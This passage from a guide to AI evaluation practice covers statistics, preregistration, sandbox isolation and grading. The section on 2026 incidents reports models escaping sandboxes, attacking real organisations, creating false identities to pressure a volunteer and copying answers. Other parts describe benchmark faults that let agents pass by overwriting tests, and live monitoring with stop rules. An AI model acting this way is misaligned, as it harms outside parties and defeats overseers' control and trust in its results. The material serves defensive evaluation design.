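The formulas so far treat the tasks as a sample of a larger body of work. An evaluator may instead want to know how well the model does on exactly these 200 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls this "benchmark accuracy" and success on all similar tasks "generalised accuracy".

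Within-task luck is the only source of error in benchmark accuracy. With five trials per task, the standard error is √(0.12 / 1,000), or 1.1 points, and the interval runs from 57.9% to 62.1%. The interval for generalised accuracy, which accounts for families, is much wider, from 50.9% to 69.1%. A provider checking whether an update has damaged performance on a fixed test suite can use the narrow interval, but the insurer needs the wide one because next month's requests will be new. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can also differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalised accuracy.

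Neither interval accounts for a badly chosen sample, such as one that leaves out a difficult kind of office work.

### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version:

log-odds of success = ability of the model + easiness of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Adding the two terms on this scale keeps the chance of success between 0 and 100%. The GLMM estimates a separate ability for each AI model. It treats the tasks' easiness as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread. The insurer's evaluator would add a third term for the family.

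Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When the GLMM suited the data, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averaging, and its intervals were narrower but still valid.

It also gave information that an average score leaves out. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models scored about 83% on both the questions about simple tables and those about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question than at the same fallacy question, but their success varied more from one table question to the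 next.

The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions that the bell curve describes the tasks fairly well, the terms combine as the equation states, and the GLMM includes every important grouping. If the insurer's evaluator left out the family term, the GLMM would have the same flaw as the first formula in this section. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that its first attempt at a mixed model for six AI models misspecified the random terms.

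Statistical models of agent results can need more terms. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed-effects model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. It includes terms for how well each AI model suits each benchmark or scaffold, because these effects can change a ranking even when the AI models' average abilities stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for results grouped at several levels like these.

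A clustered standard error is probably enough for the insurer's two models and 40 families. It is easier to check, and the insurer has no immediate use for estimates of each task's difficulty.

### Small samples

The 1.96 in the interval comes from the normal distribution, which approximates averages well when the sample is large, by the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on small samples. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

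The approximation is at its worst near 0% and 100%. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's tasks involve correspondence and the model completes them all. The standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and its lower end would be lower still if the tasks come in families. For 120 successes in 200 tasks, it runs from 53.1% to 66.5%, almost the same as the normal approximation. The insurer's evaluator would therefore make a much bigger mistake by ignoring the families than by using the normal approximation for the main score.

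Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in clustered standard errors and in paired comparisons, where two models attempt the same questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the likely success rate, and they provide the code. Their main simulations gave the Bayesian intervals some advantage, because the data came from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumed. When they varied those distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual interval.

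### Comparing two models

Before the run, the evaluator should check that the evaluation is large enough to detect the effects of interest. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. Suppose the new model's true success rate is 60%. With 40 families, one trial per task and a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the lower end of the interval will exceed 50% is about one in two. Reaching 80% power would take about 415 tasks in 83 families.

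A comparison usually needs more. When both models attempt the same independent tasks, the number required for 80% power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a task. If each model's results have a variance of 0.24 and the two correlate at 0.5, V = 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.24. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 750 shared tasks. If the models attempted separate tasks, V would be 0.48 and the evaluator would need about 1,500 tasks for each model. Sharing tasks also removes the risk that one model gets an easier set.

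A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic, however. If half of each model's variance is luck, as assumed earlier, 0.5 is the highest correlation that can be expected between single trials, even if both models find exactly the same tasks hard. With a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 1,050 shared tasks. Running each task five times with both models reduces this to about 450. Repetition helps more here than for a single score because sharing tasks has already removed part of the variance between tasks.

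With only 200 shared tasks, one trial each and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest difference that the insurer can expect to detect with 80% power is about 10 points, and more once families are included. Suppose that the older model completes 108 tasks, or 54%:

| | Older model succeeds | Older model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model succeeds** | 88 | 32 |
| **New model fails** | 20 | 60 |

The new model is ahead by 6 points, and the difference comes entirely from the 52 tasks on which the two models' results differ. The paired standard error is 3.6 points, so the interval runs from −1 to +13 points. If the evaluator analyzed the scores as if each model had been given different tasks, the interval would run from −4 to +16. Either way, the evaluator can't tell the company that the new model is better, but can rule out that it is much worse.

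Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The formula behind the example is sound, but Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9. With two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, it should be 1/12, which lowers the number of questions needed to about 730.

### Many comparisons

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-20 chance of finding a difference where there is none. An evaluator who compares every pair of six equally good models runs 15 such tests. The chance of at least one false finding would be 54% if the tests were independent. It is lower because some pairs share a model, but still far above 5%.

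One safeguard is to first run a single test of whether the models differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* does this for six models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and finds that it can change which ranking claims are credible. A positive result doesn't show which models differ, so the evaluator still has to correct for multiple comparisons when testing pairs of models.

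Two common corrections for multiple tests differ in strictness. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if no real difference exists. Without correction, four fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only results below 0.01, which leaves one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes, here the first three. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a study that screens many possible effects because it limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding.

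The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across its primary tests. It labels its other analyses, including those of individual benchmarks, as exploratory and reports their p-values uncorrected. Readers can then treat a striking exploratory result as a hypothesis to test in a later study.

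### One success in five, or five in five

Two common ways to score several trials per task are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. They can give very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. If the model has a 60% chance of success on every trial of every task, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8%.

The gap depends on whether the model fails at random or always on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this as outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is now the success rate on one task. It is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Each row below has an average success rate of 60%.

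| How the 60% comes about | At least one success in five | Five in five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 60% chance | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |
| Half of the variance lies between tasks | 83% | 34% | 0.52 |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The middle row assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

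The insurer would much prefer the last row, because it could learn which requests the model cannot handle and send them to a clerk. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for treating repeated runs as a basic requirement of an evaluation. Adding tasks usually improves the estimate of the overall success rate more than adding trials does, but running each task only once cannot distinguish the three rows, however many tasks there are.

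Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases. The results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

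This formula also overstates consistency when each task has only five runs, because a few runs often agree by chance. In the first row of the table, the true value is 0.04, but five runs would give about 0.23 on average.

Evaluators should choose a measure based on how the model will be used. A criminal who can try an attack five times and see whether it worked has a chance of success closer to pass@5. The ordinary success rate suits a company that runs each request once and sends off the result unchecked. Pass^5 matters when the same job recurs and has to work every time. Evaluators also need an interval designed for the measure they choose. When Qiu applied the design-effect correction to pass@16 on problems from ten templates, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

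### Fixing the plan in advance

The insurer's result is close enough that small choices in the analysis can decide whether the model passes. With one trial per task, the two-sided interval starts at 49.9%, and the model does not pass. An evaluator could argue that the company only cares whether the success rate is too low, and calculate a one-sided 95% bound instead. That bound is 51.5%, and the model passes. Both methods are defensible, so an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the score can choose whether the model passes.

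Preregistration means fixing and recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis before seeing the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, builds it into a six-phase protocol: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator deposits the plan in a repository that records the date. If the plan contains sensitive material, it can stay private or go to selected reviewers. At the end of the sixth phase, the evaluator adds the final report and explains every departure from the plan.

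The insurer's plan might contain these entries:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model completes at least half of the company's routine office tasks |
| Standard of proof | The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is above 50% |
| Tasks and trials | 200 tasks in 40 families; five trials each, averaged by task |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors clustered by family, for office work in general |
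| Comparison | Paired differences from the older model, with the same tasks and settings |
| Faulty tasks | A reviewer who has not seen the scores decides; both models lose the same tasks |
| Crashes | Rerun the trial if the test environment failed; count a failure if the model ran out of time |
| Main tests | One for each of the company's two decisions; all others are exploratory |
| Stopping | No new tasks or trials after anyone has seen the scores |

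The last entry prevents an easily overlooked error. If the evaluator keeps adding tasks and checking the interval until it lies entirely above 50%, a model that should fail can eventually pass by chance.

Evaluators need freedom to explore, because nobody knows in advance everything a new model will do, and some of the most useful findings come from unexpected patterns in the results. The planned analysis may also turn out not to suit the data. Carro and colleagues argue that preregistration still allows exploration and changes of plan, and only makes them visible. Their protocol includes a step for looking through the data and adjusting the analysis. An evaluator can also explore the results on some families and test any new idea on the others, much as evaluators keep tuning tasks out of the final score.

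This reply answers the objection about freedom, but preparing a plan still takes work. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations, which suggests that planning can save time later. They base their claim that preregistration reduces false findings on experience in medicine and other sciences. They illustrate PREP-Eval with six cases, but five are existing studies rewritten to fit the protocol and the sixth is hypothetical, so they cannot show whether the protocol makes AI evaluations more accurate.

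Preregistration is also harder to verify for AI evaluations than in medicine. A clinical trial takes months and many people see it happen, whereas an evaluator with a public benchmark can run a model overnight and register a plan that fits the results the next morning. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers request changes to the plan, since an evaluator who has already done the work will find it hard to make them. A stronger safeguard is for someone else to hold the tasks and release them only after the evaluator has registered the plan.

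## Implementation: building and isolating the test environment

To carry out the registered plan, the insurer's evaluator needs software that prepares each task's files, sends the request to the model, executes the model's actions and scores the result. Mistakes in this software can distort the score as much as badly chosen tasks can.

### From plan to code

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends building an evaluation from separate, interchangeable modules. The insurer's evaluator could have four:

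- **Tasks:** the requests and the starting files.
- **Model:** the connection to the model under test, with its version and settings.
- **Scaffold:** the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts.
- **Grader:** the expected results and the scoring rules.

The evaluator can then test the older model by replacing only the model module. If the grader has a bug, they can correct it and rescore the saved outputs without running new trials. The separation also helps keep the expected results out of the test environment, because only the grader needs them.

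Each version of the evaluation needs a number, such as 1.0.0. The International Network suggests raising the first part for a significant change to the design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Adding a new family of tasks to version 1.0.0 would make it 1.1.0, while correcting a file name would make it 1.0.1.

A small fix can change scores a lot, though. In the earlier example, repairing the grader that accepted empty files would count as a bug fix, yet it lowered the result from 60% to 45%. After any change that could affect scores, the evaluator should rescore or rerun both models before comparing them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. When METR added tasks and switched evaluation software, it reported the change and evaluated models again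 under the new setup.

The evaluator should also save the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code, with every result. If someone edits and commits the code between two runs but forgets to change the version number, the hashes will still differ.

A second person should review the code against the registered plan before the run, especially the parts that turn events into scores. The insurer's plan requires the evaluator to repeat a trial if the test environment fails. If the code counts every crash as the model's failure, and 5% of trials crash, a true success rate of 60% will appear as 57%, and no one could detect the error from the total alone.

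The code also relies on other people's software, which changes. After an update, a spreadsheet library might store dates differently, and the grader would then reject answers it had accepted a week earlier. To prevent this, the evaluator fixes the exact version of every library and packages the libraries in a container image, a stored copy of the programs and files from which each test environment starts. Identifying the image by its digest, a code calculated from its contents, is safer than using a label such as "latest", which may later refer to a different image.

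A container image cannot keep anything outside it from changing, such as the provider's online service. Old libraries also accumulate known security flaws, so the evaluator has to update them from time to time, give the evaluation a new version number and repeat the checks made before the first run.

### Shared or bespoke software

Evaluators can write all this code themselves or use shared evaluation software such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), or Moonshot, from Singapore. Both include many public benchmarks and code for querying models, handling errors and keeping logs. The International Network argues that such software reduces the risk of programming mistakes and makes evaluations easier for others to repeat.

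Custom code is useful when the environment is unusual, as with the insurer's old records program. Writing it also makes the evaluator choose settings that shared software fills in by default, such as how often to retry after an error. But fewer people use custom code, so fewer find its bugs, although a bug in shared software affects more evaluations. The insurer's evaluator could use Inspect to run the trials and keep the logs, and write only the tasks, the grader and the connection to the records program.

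Building a test environment on shared software does not guarantee that it is isolated. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of an environment based on AISI's testing framework and copied answers from GitHub.

### Checks before any model is tested

Before testing a model, the evaluator should check that the environment and the grader work as intended.

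| Check | Quality it protects | How a failure shows in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution passes | Internal validity | Every model fails the task, however capable it is |
| An empty or do-nothing answer fails | Internal validity | Even weak models pass, and the gap between models shrinks |
| A person can finish with the tools provided | Internal and external validity | Failures cluster in tasks that need the same tool or file |
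| No answer or answer key is reachable | Internal and construct validity | Models solve hard tasks in very few steps, and scores drop once access is closed |
| Each trial starts from a clean state | Internal validity and reproducibility | The success rate changes with the order of the trials |

A script can run the first two checks on all 200 tasks. Suppose 20 tasks can be passed by leaving the folder unchanged, for example because the model has to remove duplicate records from a file that has none. If the model completes 60% of the other 180 tasks, its score is (20 + 108) / 200, or 64%. When doing nothing is the right response, as when a form is already complete, the task can require a short note saying so. The grader can then distinguish a decision to do nothing from an empty answer.

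A reference solution can pass even when the task is impossible for the model, because the person who wrote it may have had administrator rights or a file that the model never receives. The clerk who tried out the requests during design should therefore attempt them again inside the test environment, with the model's tools and permissions. If the clerk says they would normally look up the customer in another program, the environment also differs from real work, which is a problem for external validity.

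The evaluator can check whether the model can reach the answers by logging in with its permissions, searching for the expected results and trying to open the grader's files. CAISI, the NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2, recommends removing leaked files and project histories that contain solutions, and preventing agents from editing anything used in scoring. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading the others' published transcripts.

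Data left over from earlier trials can also reveal answers. If the second trial of a spreadsheet task starts with the finished file from the first, the five trials are no longer independent, and more of them will succeed. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the files at the start of several trials. They should also reset any database or email account the trials share. Mixing the two models' trials in random order prevents leftover data from consistently favouring the model that goes second.

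### When tests reached real systems

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. It keeps answers away from the model and protects people outside the test. In 2026 several organisations found that they had misjudged how well their sandboxes worked, or what models would do with the access they had.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find secret information on another machine. Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the contractor Irregular, was connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed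 the connection until July, although the earliest incidents date from April.

In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 real systems ran malicious software that a model had published. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. The incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so an evaluator who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them. Anthropic later counted four incidents in this contractor's evaluations, and a much larger search of its transcripts found no others as serious.

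Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintended. Irregular's engineers had also invented a company name for the exercise that happened to match a real web domain. The two companies' accounts do not fully agree, because Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

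Other developers had used Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after the same kind of mix-up over a name. The legal technology organisation EDRM (2026) reported that Irregular attributed an incident involving Meta to the environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test Irregular ran in May, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

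OpenAI's own incident in July had a different cause. Its models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most tests, from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the models exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data there. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

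An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs and did not connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It expected them to use the internet for this purpose and did not explicitly forbid other uses. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

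Some of AISI's runs would also have failed the pre-run checks. Misconfigured prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its intended limits, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub. OpenAI found a similar link between impossible tasks and misbehaviour. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed through their unauthorised channel. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even with workable instructions, so impossible tasks do not fully explain what happened. But checking that each task is solvable takes little effort and removes one source of pressure on the model to go out of bounds.

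### Practical rules for isolation

**Testing the isolation.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox permits no connection except to the model. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. An earlier test is not enough, because environments change. For example, Irregular now plans to recheck its invented names before each run, since someone may have registered a matching domain since the last check.

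OpenAI's case shows that a test can miss a flaw nobody knows about yet, so evaluators need more than one barrier. OpenAI has since redesigned its network controls so that one compromised workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet.

The prompt can add a further barrier by stating the limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, which would give a model that trusts it reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and one of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

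**Evaluators should monitor runs live.** AISI detected the problem through its general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and has since begun monitoring evaluations as they run. Anthropic has built a classifier that can block a suspicious action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring.

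Monitoring is especially difficult when the task itself is an attack. Irregular found such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Telling the monitor which targets and actions are in scope should reduce false alarms. In a fully offline evaluation, the rule is simpler, because any successful connection to an outside address means the isolation has failed.

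**The evaluator should name someone who can stop the run.** This person must be reachable for as long as the models are working, and must not need anyone else's approval to stop them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The evaluator should also decide in advance what happens if the monitor itself fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US government agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October that call for shutdown policies covering this case. The agencies also advise restarting only after retesting the controls and getting senior leaders' agreement.

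**Evaluators and their contractors should agree on responsibilities in writing.** Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of the same environment. The agreement should record who configures the network, who tests it, what information the prompts include, who watches the run and who informs outsiders if something goes wrong. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that a customer should be able to find out later whether a faulty configuration affected its runs. The contractor can determine this only if it saved the environment's version and configuration with each run.

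The customer also needs a way to check that the contractor has fixed the fault. The Record quotes a critic who objects that Irregular's account contains no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them.

### Isolation and realism

Isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some cyber evaluations need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A model that fails offline might succeed if it could download a tool or read a manual, so a developer relying on the offline score could underestimate the risk.

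InfoCom reports that the 499 signatories of an open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the opposing view and ask organisations to keep models with cyberattack capabilities offline by default. Anthropic now keeps its models offline by default in outside cyber evaluations. It considers exceptions for unreleased models based on whether it can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope. AISI requires a justification for internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made the changes it promised and could resume most of its evaluations.

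Models may get much of the benefit of internet access without access to the whole internet. CAISI found in its transcripts that models most often used the internet to install software packages. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and in cyber evaluations it allows package installation and access to a list of approved domains. Evaluators can also put copies of packages and manuals inside the sandbox. These copies will not cover everything a model might look for, so the report should describe the restriction and present the score as performance under it.

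An agent that handles the insurer's correspondence could email a real customer or change a real record, even though its tasks involve no hacking. The evaluator should give it a copy of the records program filled with invented customers, and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. Their email addresses should use a domain the insurer owns, so that they look ordinary to the model and any message that escapes reaches only the insurer.

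## Implementation: scoring the answers

Once the environment works, the evaluator needs a grader for each kind of task. Some of the insurer's tasks produce a single figure, such as the amount due on a claim, which a program can compare with the expected figure. Others produce a repaired spreadsheet, which a program has to open and test. A letter to a customer has no single correct version, so a person or a model judge (a language model used as a grader) has to read it.

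| Method | What it can score | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Short answers with one correct form | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form | Almost nothing |
| Program tests | Code, files and changes to a database or website | Passes work with faults that the tests do not cover | Expert time to write the tests, then little per answer |
| Experts with a rubric | Letters, plans and reports | Experts differ in strictness | Minutes or hours of expert time per answer |
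| Model judge with a rubric | The same open-ended answers | Consistent bias, for example towards long answers | Little per answer, plus expert time to check the judge |

One task can need several scoring methods. In a letter, a program can check the claim number and the amount, while a person or a judge model scores the tone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using the same graders and rubrics for every model, even when the models receive different prompts.

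### Matching and program tests

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and turned the faults they found into a checklist. One part covers the tasks and another the report. The part on scoring concerns what they call outcome validity, which means that an attempt passes the grader if, and only if, the agent has done the task. Its main checks depend on the method:

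- **Matching text.** The grader should accept equivalent answers, such as "£1,200" and "1200 pounds". If it only looks for a word inside the answer, it must not accept "not approved" for "approved", or an answer that lists every possibility.
- **Testing code.** People should review the tests, and the tests should cover unusual inputs and give the same verdict each time.
- **Comparing states.** The grader should accept every end state that a correct solution could produce. It should also look for changes that nobody requested. If the model has to update one customer's address, the grader should check that the other customers' records are unchanged.
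- **Using a model judge.** The evaluator needs evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in scoring, seven had faults in the tasks, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table shows some of these faults and one from CVE-Bench, a hacking test that the team repaired.

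| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
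| CVE-Bench | Any database query containing the word SLEEP passes as a timing attack | Scores 32.5 points too high |

The first two figures show how much an agent can gain from a fault, and ordinary agents may have gained much less. Even so, the agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The ten benchmarks are also popular ones, chosen to cover different abilities and grading methods, so their fault rate may not apply to benchmarks in general.

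A program test can also be too strict, like the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI found rejecting correct solutions.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Even a sound test may not check everything its users care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

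The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. The adjustment is based on the assumption that the maintainers wrongly reject good changes from models as often as good changes from people.

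Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests should have caught these errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly passed these changes, since they measure only whether the code works. A company that wants code it can use without rewriting also needs to check how well the code is written and whether it follows the project's conventions.

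The opposite error, where a valid change fails the tests, was rare. The maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the rejections and does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability.

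The insurer's evaluator could run a small version of this study by giving a clerk 30 spreadsheets that passed the program's tests and asking which ones the clerk would send on unchanged.

### Writing a rubric

Evaluators can avoid open-ended answers by turning tasks into multiple-choice questions, but the AI Security Institute's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* points out that a model may then find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Open-ended answers don't have this problem, but they need a rubric that states what an answer must contain to earn each score.

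*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how the institute wrote rubrics for laboratory plans in 2024. Each score from 0 to 10 adds its own requirements to those of the lower scores. The judge works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the plan fails. A plan that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. A separate count gives one to four points for each requirement met, so a plan with one serious omission still gets credit for the rest.

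For a letter that asks a customer for a missing document, the insurer's rubric might be:

| Score | Requirement, in addition to those above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Addresses the right customer about the right claim |
| 2 | Names the missing document and explains how to send it |
| 3 | Gives the correct deadline and invents no facts |
| 4 | Does not blame the customer, and needs no editing before it goes out |

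Only a 4 would count as a success, because the company wants letters it can send without reading them first. The criterion "does not blame the customer" is easier to apply consistently than "is tactful", although it covers only part of tact.

The evaluator should try the rubric on real answers before the main run. In one of the institute's tasks, the model had to plan the genetic modification of a petunia. Experts regraded a small sample of the plans that the judge had graded as feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name the vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the judge had accepted a generic one. Pencharz and colleagues suggest deleting the requirement if the experts agree that the name is unnecessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if they insist on the name.

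The experts in this check saw only plans that the judge had passed, so they could not find good plans that it had failed. The judge probably failed some, because judges tend to give low scores to valid approaches that the rubric does not mention.

More elaborate instructions do not necessarily make a better judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of building a judge, using essays, biology answers, records of agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests, all of which people had already scored. The best method put the whole rubric into a single prompt. Its average error was lower than the baseline judges' by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria and having software rewrite the prompt both did worse.

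The single prompt was also about as accurate as people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison involved only three people for the essays and three for the biology answers, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4.1. The time people need is easier to generalise from. The biology graders took about four hours to grade 48 answers, or five minutes per answer. At that pace, one person would need about 170 hours to grade the 2,000 answers in the insurer's plan (two models, 200 tasks, five trials each).

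### Checking a model judge

An evaluator can check a judge in five steps:

1. **Draw a representative sample of answers.** It should include every model, every kind of task, and answers that the judge passed and failed.
2. **Have people label the sample blind.** They should not know the judge's score or which model wrote the answer. Two people should label at least some of the same answers, to show how far experts agree with each other.
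3. **Measure agreement beyond chance.**
4. **Calculate the errors separately for each model.** A judge may be more lenient towards one model's style than another's.
5. **Freeze the judge.** The evaluator fixes its version, prompt, rubric and settings, and repeats the check if any of them changes.

The evaluator should also keep the judge's logs, as the International Network recommends, so that a reviewer can see why an answer failed. A judge can score the same answer differently from run to run, so Pencharz and colleagues ran theirs ten times on each plan and used the median, although this doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

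The third step matters because raw agreement can be misleading. If only 5% of answers are good, a judge that fails everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

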